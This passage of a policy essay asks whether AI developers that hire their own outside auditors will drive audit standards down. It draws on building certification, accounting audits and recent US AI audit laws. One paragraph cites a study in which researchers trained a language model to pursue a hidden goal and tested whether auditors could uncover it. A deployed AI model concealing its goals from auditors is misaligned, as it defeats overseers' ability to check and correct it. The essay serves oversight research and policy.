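# Will a private market for AI assurance race to the bottom?

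## AI audits, private building approval and the meaning of a race to the bottom

In an AI audit, an outside person or body examines an AI system or the company that builds it (the developer). The audit is meant to give customers, governments and the public grounds to trust claims they cannot check themselves. Audits are one part of AI assurance, which also includes outside testing and certification.

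Six large AI developers and suppliers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six have since agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. Illinois has gone further with a law that will require the largest developers to commission audits from 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

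An auditor hired by an AI developer has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. If several auditors compete for that contract, the most lenient may win it. AI audits have barely begun, so it is hard to tell from them alone whether this happens. Private building approval works in a similar way and has a record going back decades.

### What an AI audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. It defines evaluation as measuring or analyzing the properties of a model or an organization. In an audit, a qualified party uses these activities systematically to examine a company's records, technology and claims, then reports whether the claims are accurate or whether the company meets a standard. Testing whether a model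 can help write malware is an evaluation, and it becomes closer to an audit if the tester also checks that the developer switched on the safeguards it describes and that its own policy allowed the release.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish audits of a model, a company's security and its governance. An audit can also check compliance with a law. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, contrast a technical audit, which measures a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias, with a compliance audit, which checks whether an organization has completed the steps that a rule requires. How much a compliance audit examines therefore depends on the rule. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but Miranda Bogen and colleagues, in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, judge its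 scope too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

Much of this work involves no software testing. The kit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) consists of a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric for scoring both the process and its results, and a report template.

Audits also differ in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet achievable. They found that, as of January 2026, most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary user has, and outside assessments mostly covered models rather than how companies make decisions. Two developers may therefore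 both receive clean reports even though one was checked much more thoroughly than the other.

### Who does the work today

Much of the specialist safety testing comes from small non-profits. One of the best known is METR, which assesses what the most capable models can do and what risks follow. METR began as an evaluator, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* plainly denies that METR ever meant to claim it had audited anything. It has since moved closer to auditing. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels, though several of their co-authors work at METR. Among the other non-profits, Apollo Research specializes in deception by models and SecureBio in biological risks. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the non-profits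 and institutes together employ perhaps a few hundred people full time on the most advanced systems.

Several kinds of commercial firms are entering the market. Start-ups such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test whether a model's safeguards hold up under attack. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Security assessors and accountants bring methods from older fields. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and a company named AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Desai, who runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, correctly points out that the White House accord does not define who qualifies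 as an auditor or what independence requires.

Some outside work for developers is contracting rather than assurance. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists cases where outsiders mainly add expertise or staff during busy periods of testing. Such work should not reassure anyone outside the company.

In the strict usage that Groves and colleagues set out, an auditor under contract to the company it audits is a "second party", and only a reviewer without such a contract is a "third party". They concede that the line blurs in practice and that people call both kinds of audit "independent". In the strict usage, an auditor that a developer hires under the White House accord is a second party.

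### Private building certification

In private building certification, the government writes a building code, and a licensed private certifier checks building work against it for a fee. The code covers structure, fire safety, waterproofing and much else. Certifiers are called building surveyors in the Australian state of Victoria and were, until recently, called approved inspectors in England. The owner or property developer usually hires the certifier before work begins. The certifier reads the plans, visits the site at certain stages (for instance, before concrete covers the reinforcing steel) and inspects the finished building. Depending on the place and the type of building, the certifier's approval may be required before work starts or before people move in. Only council inspectors used to do this job, and in many places they still compete for it.

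The parallel with AI is fairly close. The property developer corresponds to the AI developer, the certifier to the auditor, and the building code to a safety standard, though AI has no settled one.

Building is also a useful comparison because the harms are similar. A bad building can kill people, and its worst faults are often hidden behind plaster or under tiles and may take years to show. The people harmed are mostly later buyers, tenants and neighbors, who had no part in choosing the certifier. An AI system can also have dangerous faults that users cannot see, and Brundage and colleagues warn that developers may run some risky systems only inside the company, where no customer could test them. Victims of a cyberattack that a model made possible would likewise have had no part in choosing the auditor who approved the model's safeguards.

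Building inspection has failed under both private and public inspectors. Australian states that let clients choose private certifiers had a series of costly apartment defects. In London, a council's own inspectors signed off the refurbishment of Grenfell Tower before the 2017 fire that killed 72 people.

### Four features that people run together

Arguments about auditors being "in the pocket" of their clients usually combine several features of a market, each of which can change without the others.

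Client choice means that the inspected party selects its inspector. The main alternative is independent assignment, in which a regulator or other third party decides who checks what. Stein and colleagues expect auditors chosen by the audited company to be lenient so that they are chosen again, and auditors appointed by a public body to do good work for the same reason. These are idealized types from the auditing literature, and their study did not measure how well any audits worked.

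Paying for an inspection is separate from choosing the inspector. An owner may have to pay the council's inspection fee without any say over which inspector comes. Conversely, a developer can have a good deal of choice without paying a fee. METR states on its website that it is funded by donations, and developers give it access to their models and free use of them. But METR cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

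The number of competitors matters because a client can shop around only if there are other auditors to choose from. But competition can also favor strict auditors, because a client may pay extra for their approval if buyers, insurers or courts give it more weight.

Oversight of the checker includes licensing, penalties, and back-checks, which are repeat inspections of a sample of the work. In the United States, listed companies pay the firms that audit them, but a public board, the PCAOB, inspects those firms.

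| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Competitors | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private certifier | Owner or property developer | Owner or property developer | Many | State licensing body |
| Council inspector with a local monopoly | Council | Owner, through a fee | None | Council |
| Auditor of a US listed company | The company | The company | A few large firms for the biggest clients | PCAOB |
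| METR testing an unreleased model | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors, with free access from the developer | A handful | No official body |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Developer | Developer | Unclear, since the accord has no entry rules | No official body so far |

Inspections may be bad in a market where clients choose and pay their inspectors, many inspectors compete, and oversight is weak. The bad inspections alone do not show which of these features is to blame, so a reform that changes only one of them may miss the cause.

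### Leniency, races and plain bad work

Leniency means passing work that a competent checker with no stake in the outcome would fail. The natural way to look for it is a back-check, in which such a checker inspects a random sample of approved work against the same standard and counts what should have failed. Other evidence is weaker, because a pass rate of 98% could mean lenient inspectors or good builders, and a defect that appears after ten years might be one that any inspector would have missed.

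A race to the bottom means more than lenient checking. Leniency must also grow, and it must grow because competition moves business toward the more lenient checkers. Suppose every certifier in a city passes one faulty job in ten, and did so a decade ago when there were half as many certifiers. These certifiers are lenient, possibly dangerously so, but this isn't a race to the bottom because their leniency hasn't grown.

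A little arithmetic shows what a race would look like. Let $s_i$ be the share of all faulty jobs that goes to checker $i$, and $l_i$ the fraction of those jobs that the checker passes. The fraction of faulty jobs that gets through the whole market is then

$$L = \sum_i s_i \, l_i$$

$L$ can rise because individual checkers relax, which raises $l_i$, or because clients move to checkers who were already lax, which shifts $s_i$. Suppose a strict checker passes 5% of faulty jobs and a lax one passes 25%. If each gets half of the faulty jobs, 15% get through. If the lax checker's share grows to 80%, 21% get through, although neither checker has changed. If the strict one then relaxes to 15% in the hope of winning clients back, 23% get through.

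Evidence of a race to the bottom would be back-check results that get worse as more checkers enter a market, or records of strict checkers losing clients to lenient ones. Both patterns can have other causes. A building boom can attract new certifiers and overstretch all of them, and clients may leave strict certifiers because they are slow, not because they are strict.

Inspectors can also do poor work honestly. A certifier on a low fee may spend one hour on a site that needs three, or may not understand fire engineering. AI evaluators already face similar limits. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, and often only days, with a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. A back-check cannot distinguish poor inspection from leniency, because both let faulty work through. A pass counts as lenient only if the checker's stake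 in pleasing the client explains it. One way to test this is to stop clients from choosing their checker and see whether results improve. Another is to raise fees or improve training while still letting clients choose.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Assigning inspectors independently of the client does little if they lack the skill to spot the fault. Competition can also cause poor work by pushing fees so low that nobody can afford to look properly. Standards then fall even though no inspector is favoring a client, and a minimum fee might help more than changing how inspectors are chosen.

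There are three main views about a private market for AI audits. The first is that auditors hired by developers will compete on leniency. The second is that qualified private auditors will keep their standards because they could lose their licenses and reputations and because the government oversees them. The third is that someone other than the developer should choose the auditor, pay the auditor, or both. The views differ on five questions: whether choosing and paying one's own inspector causes leniency, whether client choice caused Australia's building failures, whether the reforms that followed there worked, whether public inspectors do better, and how much of the building evidence applies to AI.

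## The view that auditors hired by developers will compete on leniency

Several recent US laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private AI auditors licensed or designated by a government. Developers would usually choose and pay the IVO that audits them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that this will make IVOs lenient.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, agrees with supporters of IVOs that private specialists understand the most advanced AI systems better than legislators do. But he argues that an IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and that a developer that shops around will find a lenient one. He therefore expects competition between IVOs to lower standards, though supporters expect it to raise them.

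In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht compares private AI regulators with the credit-rating agencies that gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Even Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's IVO bill, partly shares this worry. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* ranks an OpenAI proposal below two others because developers would hire their own auditors, with no government licensing and no rules to protect the auditors' financial independence.

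### The argument, premise by premise

The argument depends on five conditions. The first is that an adverse finding must harm the developer, perhaps by delaying a release, putting off customers or giving a regulator grounds to act. Under Illinois's new law, for example, the attorney general can read the full audit report and the developer must publish a summary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). If a bad report changed nothing, developers would have no reason to avoid strict auditors.

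The developer must also be able to switch auditors. Two acceptable auditors are enough, and Weil notes that a pilot program in Connecticut may approve up to five IVOs. The developer may never have to switch, because an auditor that expects to lose the contract can soften its report in advance. A developer can also ask each auditor about its methods before signing a contract and choose the one whose tests look easiest. But after a switch, the new auditor has to learn the developer's systems, and outsiders may be suspicious of a developer that drops its auditor just after a bad report.

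The argument also assumes that the auditor values repeat fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. But Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, judged that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of people able to do them. An auditor with a waiting list loses little when one client leaves, so this assumption may be weaker now than it will be in a mature market.

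For auditors to compete on leniency, it must rarely come to light. A fault in a model may never cause visible harm, and if it does, it can be hard to prove that the auditor should have caught it. Faveri and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how good a system has to be to pass, and that the threshold could be 50%, 80% or 81%. Without an agreed threshold, a lenient auditor can defend almost any decision as a judgment call.

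Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licenses of auditors who grade too easily. Weil answers that only a public agency that understands the technology and can stand up to powerful companies could police auditors this way, and that a government with such an agency would have much less reason to hand the work to private auditors. Weil seems right that the agency would need expertise but somewhat overstates how much, since re-checking one audit in ten takes fewer experts than doing all ten.

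The last premise is that people other than the developer and its customers bear much of the harm. Weil uses it to explain why manufacturers can pay Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety certifier, without ruining its standards. People who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would burn, so they want a safety mark they can trust, and manufacturers pay for rigorous tests to satisfy them. But a rogue AI model might attack a company that has no dealings with the developer, so customers have little reason to insist on a strict audit. The premise fits some AI risks better than others. A business that buys an AI agent suffers if the agent leaks its data, so it may well want a strict auditor to check for that fault.

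### When honest work pays

The economics behind the argument comes from research on financial auditing. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Leniency mostly concerns reporting, when an auditor who knows about a problem must decide whether to report it and risk losing the client.

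Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, explain why DeAngelo thought clients had power over their auditors. An auditor spends much of the first year learning how the client works, so later audits cost less. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below cost for the first year and plan to recover the loss from later fees. Economists call this later income above the cost of the work a client-specific quasi-rent, and the auditor loses it if the client leaves early.

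Income from other clients, by contrast, discourages leniency, because those clients may also leave if a lenient report comes to light. DeAngelo concluded that large auditors should be more independent than small ones because they have more to lose. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year. However, the client's influence over the auditor does not depend entirely on falling costs, because repeat work can be profitable for other reasons.

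A simple condition captures the trade-off. An auditor who has found a serious fault, and who cares only about money, will report it if

$$d \times (R + L) \ge s \times V$$

The right-hand side is the expected cost of honesty. $V$ is the value of future fees from this client, minus the cost of the work, and $s$ is how much an adverse finding raises the chance of losing the client. The left-hand side is the expected cost of leniency. $d$ is the chance that leniency is discovered, $R$ is the other business the auditor would then lose, and $L$ is its liability in damages and fines.

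Hypothetical numbers illustrate the condition. Suppose future fees from the client are worth $10 million and an adverse finding adds a 50% chance of losing them. Honesty then costs the auditor $5 million on average. Suppose also that exposure would cost the auditor $40 million in other business and $20 million in liability. Leniency then costs $3 million on average if the chance of exposure is 5%, and $6 million if it is 10%. Leniency is more profitable than honesty when the chance of exposure is below about 8%.

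The 40 million in other business could come from four more clients of the same size. An auditor with only two clients has just 10 million in other business to lose, so a 10% chance of exposure no longer keeps it honest. It may also be unable to pay 20 million in damages, which weakens the deterrent further.

| Illustrative auditor (amounts in millions of dollars) | R | L | Cost of honesty | Cost of leniency at d = 0.05 | Cost of leniency at d = 0.10 | Honesty pays once d reaches |
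|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal clients | 40 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8.3% |
| Two equal clients | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 16.7% |
| Two equal clients, able to pay only 5 in damages | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 33.3% |

This matters for AI because there are few large developers. Six companies signed the White House accord. If three auditors split them equally, each would have two clients.

Even a large auditor may have less to lose than its client list suggests. A company may drop a disgraced accountant because investors no longer trust the company's accounts, but an AI developer whose customers ignore audits has no such reason to switch auditors and might welcome one with a reputation for leniency. $R$ is then close to zero unless a regulator takes away the auditor's license.

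### How competition changes the condition

More competition gives a developer more auditors to choose from, which raises $s$. This is the main way competition could produce a race to the bottom rather than a fixed amount of leniency. The effect of lower fees is less obvious. If competition halves every fee, it also halves $V$, so the auditor has less to lose from other clients but also less to gain from keeping this one.

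Lower fees do more damage if the client can offer something besides repeat work. In *The Market for Liars*, McLennan and Park (2003) model a company that hires an auditor once and can offer a bribe if the audit goes badly. They note that in practice the bribe might be a consulting contract. An auditor with a good reputation refuses any bribe smaller than the chance of being caught multiplied by the value of all its future fees. Suppose it earns 5 million dollars a year and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. Its future fees are worth 45 million today, so with a 10% chance of exposure it refuses any bribe below 4.5 million. If competition halves its fees, that threshold falls to 2.25 million.

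Auditors in this model stay honest only if they have profits worth protecting, so something must limit the number of rivals. If too large a share of auditors have good reputations, their fees fall so low that they start to accept bribes. McLennan and Park therefore give a reason to fear competition even among auditors who all begin with good reputations. Their result depends on reputations being hard to build from nothing and on fees alone keeping auditors honest.

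### What a liability shield adds

Weil argues that the conflict gets worse when passing an audit also protects the developer from lawsuits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an early version of California's IVO bill would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model.

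A developer that may have to pay damages has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the cost, but if a certificate shields it from liability, it has a reason to do only what earns the certificate. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance of having to pay $200 million over a flawed model. Full immunity is then worth $20 million on average, on top of anything else the developer gains from passing.

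The developer then has a stronger reason to leave an auditor who refuses to pass it. In the five-client example, if the added chance of losing the client rises from 50% to 80%, honesty costs the auditor 8 million instead of 5 million. Leniency is then more profitable again at a 10% chance of exposure. A shield could also make exposure less likely, since lawsuits are one way outsiders might learn how carefully the auditor worked.

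Weil wrote in July 2026 that California's SB 813 had failed, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The bill had apparently lost its immunity provision by then. A July summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no liability shield and includes conflicts of interest among the grounds for suspending an auditor. In Connecticut's pilot, as Weil describes it, certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it, so the objection still applies there, but with less force.

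### How rewards for auditing can sustain poor auditors

Poor auditors can also survive because careful work costs more than it earns. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies this with evolutionary game theory, which models players who gradually copy the strategies that earn others the most.

The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that can reward auditors but cannot tell good ones from poor ones. Each auditor moves first and decides whether to invest in better tools and staff. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of profit if it gets no reward, while a poor auditor catches none and breaks even.

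The companies compete in pairs for a large prize, which goes to the first to market with a new AI capability. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches the unsafe company, it must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Each company sees how good its auditor is before deciding how to behave, so it can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it has a good auditor.

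Bova et al. compare two kinds of reward, each set at 1.2 units. One, the "Adversarial Incentive", is a bounty for catching unsafe companies. The other, the "Vigilant Incentive", is regular pay that the government takes back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Putting their numbers into their payoff formulas gives the following profits for auditors.

| What companies do | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, regular pay | Poor auditor, regular pay |
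|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, the poor auditor does better in every row. A larger bounty would not solve the problem, because it would still pay only for catching unsafe behavior, not for preventing it. Companies behave well once they see a good auditor, who then has nobody to catch. The auditor stops investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe and stay that way.

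Regular pay reverses the result in the bottom row because the good auditor, whose companies are safe, keeps its money, while the poor auditor loses its money because its companies are unsafe. If poor auditors catch nobody, the pay only has to exceed the extra cost of good work, which is 1 unit here. Many auditors, but not all, then become good. When companies are always safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 units and a good one earns 0.2, so some auditors become complacent and unsafe behavior can return.

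Bounties do harm even when combined with regular pay. When they made up 20% of the reward, the benefits of regular pay collapsed. A penalty for negligent auditors worked better and, if large enough, eliminated poor auditing except where the risk of disaster was low. This result fits the role of liability in the honesty condition. But Bova et al. warn that if good auditors also risk large fines, they may leave the market.

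The model only partly supports the leniency argument. Its low-quality auditors save money on tools and staff, but none of them is lenient to keep a company's business. The government pays the reward, companies cannot shop for an auditor, and the model leaves out collusion. Bova et al. do expect companies in an open market to pay more to auditors they believe will judge them favorably, but add that some may prefer to pay for prestige.

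Bova et al.'s results on market size do not suggest a race to the bottom either. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference. If the model included competition between auditors, they would expect a market with few auditors to have a smaller share of good ones, which is the opposite of what the race argument predicts. Cutting the number of AI companies to 10 made regular pay less effective, and the market for the most advanced AI is at least that concentrated.

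Faveri and colleagues expect a race to the bottom among the organizations that train and certify AI auditors. Two such programs existed when they wrote, and they thought more would follow. Each program can attract students by being cheaper and quicker than its rivals, so the quality of training may fall. This could weaken audits even if developers had no say in who audited them, because a poorly trained auditor might miss a fault without meaning to be lenient.

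Their remedy is a legal minimum for training and credentials. They also suggest that governments could at least require companies to complete assessments, without specifying what the assessments must contain. This seems unwise if leniency is the worry, because the developer and its auditor could then agree on an easy test.

### Which premises researchers can test

All five premises are empirical claims, and so is the honesty condition's assumption that auditors respond to money in roughly the way it describes. Some auditors may report faults even when doing so loses them money, because they care about safety, and many people who work on AI evaluations chose the field for that reason.

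| Premise | Main part of the condition | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse findings cost the developer | s | Compare release delays and lost contracts after adverse and clean reports |
| The developer can switch | s | Record how often developers change auditors after each kind of report |
| The auditor values repeat fees | V | Compare an auditor's reports on its most and least valuable clients |
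| Leniency rarely comes to light | d | Back-check a random sample of audits and see how many of the failures were already public |
| Others bear the harm | R | See whether customers avoid developers whose auditor has lost its reputation |

Accounting researchers have tested whether auditors favor valuable clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) used data on 6,747 US companies audited by the largest accounting firms in 1996. Measured by sales, even the biggest client made up less than 0.2% of its audit firm's client base. But local offices sign the reports, and the average client made up about 8% of its office's client base. If dependence on fees makes auditors lenient, the leniency should show up in those offices.

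Reynolds and Francis looked at 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow. Auditors formally warned that 224 of them might not survive the next year. Companies that were large relative to the audit office's other clients were more likely to get this warning, after allowing for their financial condition. These large clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation outweighed their wish to keep a valuable client.

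This is evidence against the idea that depending on a client's fees must lead to leniency. But the accounting firms had many other clients and faced large lawsuits, so $R$ and $L$ were both high. A small AI auditor with two clients might behave differently. The study also assumed that auditors reported honestly on their smaller clients, so it would have missed any leniency that auditors showed to large and small clients alike.

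## The view that qualified private auditors will keep their standards, and the laws that rely on it

Supporters of private AI auditors accept that money can tempt an auditor to please its client. They therefore want the government to license auditors, set the goals they must meet and remove the lax ones. They want AI auditors to have as much to lose as the accounting firms that Reynolds and Francis studied.

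### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) give the fullest version of this view in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI developers. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation does not make companies meet those demands.

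They propose a market in regulation. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes for self-driving cars. Private regulators then apply for licenses. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. The private regulator works out the detailed requirements and checks that its clients meet them. The government tracks the results and can take away the license of a private regulator that falls short.

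The IVOs in recent US laws and bills are a milder version of this idea. An IVO largely chooses its own tests for assessing a developer, but it does not usually write rules that the developer must obey.

In theory, holding private regulators to a fixed safety target prevents a race to the bottom. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect a dangerous fault can charge less than its rivals without letting more faults through. One that cuts its price by checking less carefully will miss the target and lose its license. Competition then improves methods and lowers prices without reducing safety.

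This only works if the government can tell whether a private regulator has met the target. It probably can with cars, because crashes are common enough to count, but AI disasters are harder. Suppose the government will tolerate a 1% chance per year that any given developer causes a catastrophe, and a lenient regulator lets the risk rise to 3%. If that regulator oversees six developers for five years, there is still a 40% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. With a strict regulator that keeps the risk at 1%, the chance is 74%. So even after five years without a catastrophe, which is a long time in AI, the government would have little evidence of which kind of regulator it had licensed.

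*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), an earlier paper by the same two authors, gives the more promising example of commercial drones whose AI an attacker might fool with misleading inputs. A government could stage such attacks itself and count how many succeed, instead of waiting for a crash. It may be possible to test the most advanced models in a similar way, for instance by measuring how often a safeguard fails under attack. But the target would then be a test score, which a developer could improve without becoming much safer.

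### Legal protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies that set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify and regularly audit it. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

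Ball's proposal includes several safeguards. A developer that was reckless or deceitful would lose its protection. The private body could withdraw a certificate, and the government could revoke the license of a body that ignored violations.

Weil's objection to liability shields applies here. However, the shield could also make developers care about their auditor's standards. If developers lost their legal protection when their auditor lost its license, choosing a lax auditor would be risky. The effect depends on how likely developers think revocation is. If they expect the government never to revoke a license, they have a strong incentive to choose the most lenient auditor.

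Fathom backs licensing too. Its California bill began with a legal benefit like Ball's and lost it on the way to becoming law.

### How much a license can deter

A license matters because concern for reputation may not be enough to keep an auditor honest. A developer might keep a disgraced auditor, but it would have to replace one that could no longer legally do the work. In the honesty condition, licensing therefore increases what an auditor stands to lose if it is caught.

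This has two limits. First, a license is worth less to an auditor with few clients. Second, a government may not dare to revoke a license when there are few auditors. In 2005, the US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the accounting firm KPMG over illegal tax shelters in exchange for $456 million and outside monitoring. Arthur Andersen had collapsed three years earlier, leaving only four firms able to audit the largest companies, and a conviction might have reduced them to three. If only three IVOs could audit the most advanced AI models, revoking one license could leave a third of the developers without an auditor.

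Licensing too many auditors also causes problems, because developers can shop around more easily and fees may fall too low to motivate auditors to keep their standards. The case for regulatory markets depends on licensing neither too few nor too many, and nobody knows the right number for AI.

### Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of private governance often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on electrical goods across the United States. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were worried about the new electric wiring. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and later charged manufacturers for the right to use its label. It sends inspectors to factories to check that the products made there match the sample it tested.

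Today UL operates in a market where clients choose and pay the laboratory. Since 1988, the US workplace safety agency OSHA has recognized competing laboratories that can approve certain equipment for use at work, and a manufacturer can use any laboratory recognized for that type of test. OSHA checks the laboratories and can withdraw its recognition. Supporters want a similar system for AI, in which private experts compete and a public body can remove bad ones.

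Weil instead credits UL's standards to buyers, who were the ones in danger from a faulty product. UL's origins strengthen his point, because its first backers were insurers, who lost money whenever a faulty lamp burned down a house they covered. They therefore had good reason to want strict tests, and no manufacturer could withdraw their funding.

AI auditors mostly lack such backers. Insurers might play this role if they covered large AI losses, but the losses from a catastrophe could exceed what they would agree to insure. UL also tests against detailed published standards. Measuring whether a product leaks a dangerous current leaves less room for leniency than judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

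UL is therefore good evidence that a private certifier can do useful work for clients who choose and pay it, but weaker evidence that licensing alone keeps certifiers strict, because many other pressures pushed UL to be strict. Its long survival also does not show how many unsafe products it passed. Finding that out would require rechecking products that carry its mark.

### If the state can police auditors, does it need them?

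Checking an audit takes less work than doing one, so a government able to police auditors may still need them, though Weil doubts this. An auditor has to plan the audit, learn how the company operates, choose the tests and run them all. A public inspector can start from the auditor's files and repeat only some of the tests.

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer hires one of several approved auditing organizations, and regulators in countries including the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan can use its report instead of visiting every factory themselves. The regulators assess the auditing organizations and sit in on some of their audits. The program shows that governments can supervise auditors in a technical field, but not that this supervision eliminates leniency.

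The saving is smaller when there are few audits. If six AI developers each have one audit a year, re-checking one audit in ten means one re-check about every 20 months. A lenient auditor with two clients might go five years without having an audit re-checked. In a market this small, the government would have to look at most audits every year, which is closer to what Weil describes.

But the government could still check only part of each audit. Suppose an audit approves 200 safeguards and should have failed 10 of them. An inspector who re-tests 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of those 10, and re-testing 40 raises the chance to 90%. In the earlier example with five equal clients, honesty was more profitable once the chance of exposure passed about 8%. Even a small sample could therefore change an auditor's behavior if the government treated wrong approvals as evidence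 of leniency and acted on them. One wrong approval could be an honest mistake, so the inspector would need to find several, or find them mostly in the auditor's work for its best clients.

A government could also test auditors by giving them a model with a known fault. Marks and colleagues ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Such a test shows whether auditors have enough skill and access. It would not show whether they are lenient with clients, because auditors who know they are being tested have no client to please.

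The objection is stronger for the largest developers than for the rest of the market. With a few more experts, the public institutes in Britain and the United States might be able to audit half a dozen companies, but they could not audit every employer that uses AI to screen job applicants. Private auditors under public supervision may be the only practical way to audit those employers. Australian states took a similar risk when they licensed private building certifiers.

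### Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors

Illinois has the first US law that requires audits of the most advanced AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

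The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. The rule covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A developer that crosses the threshold later has 90 days to hire an auditor.

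The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it follows its own framework. The framework must cover several topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the developer writes the framework, and the act sets no limit on acceptable risk. A developer can therefore write an undemanding framework that even a strict auditor might have to pass. This is a big departure from Hadfield and Clark's proposal, in which the government decides what counts as safe enough.

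The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them. These rules stop a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from rewarding a lenient auditor by hiring it again, which is the main worry. The act sets no limit on how many years an auditor may keep the same client. It also does not mention consulting work, so it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

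The rules on who qualifies as an auditor are also loose. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Illinois doesn't register or approve auditors, so in practice the developer is the first to decide whether its auditor is good enough.

The act is stronger on access. The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents at the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Auditors should still get much more access than ordinary users, but these restrictions could make it harder for anyone to check their work later.

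#### Whether Illinois sees the full report

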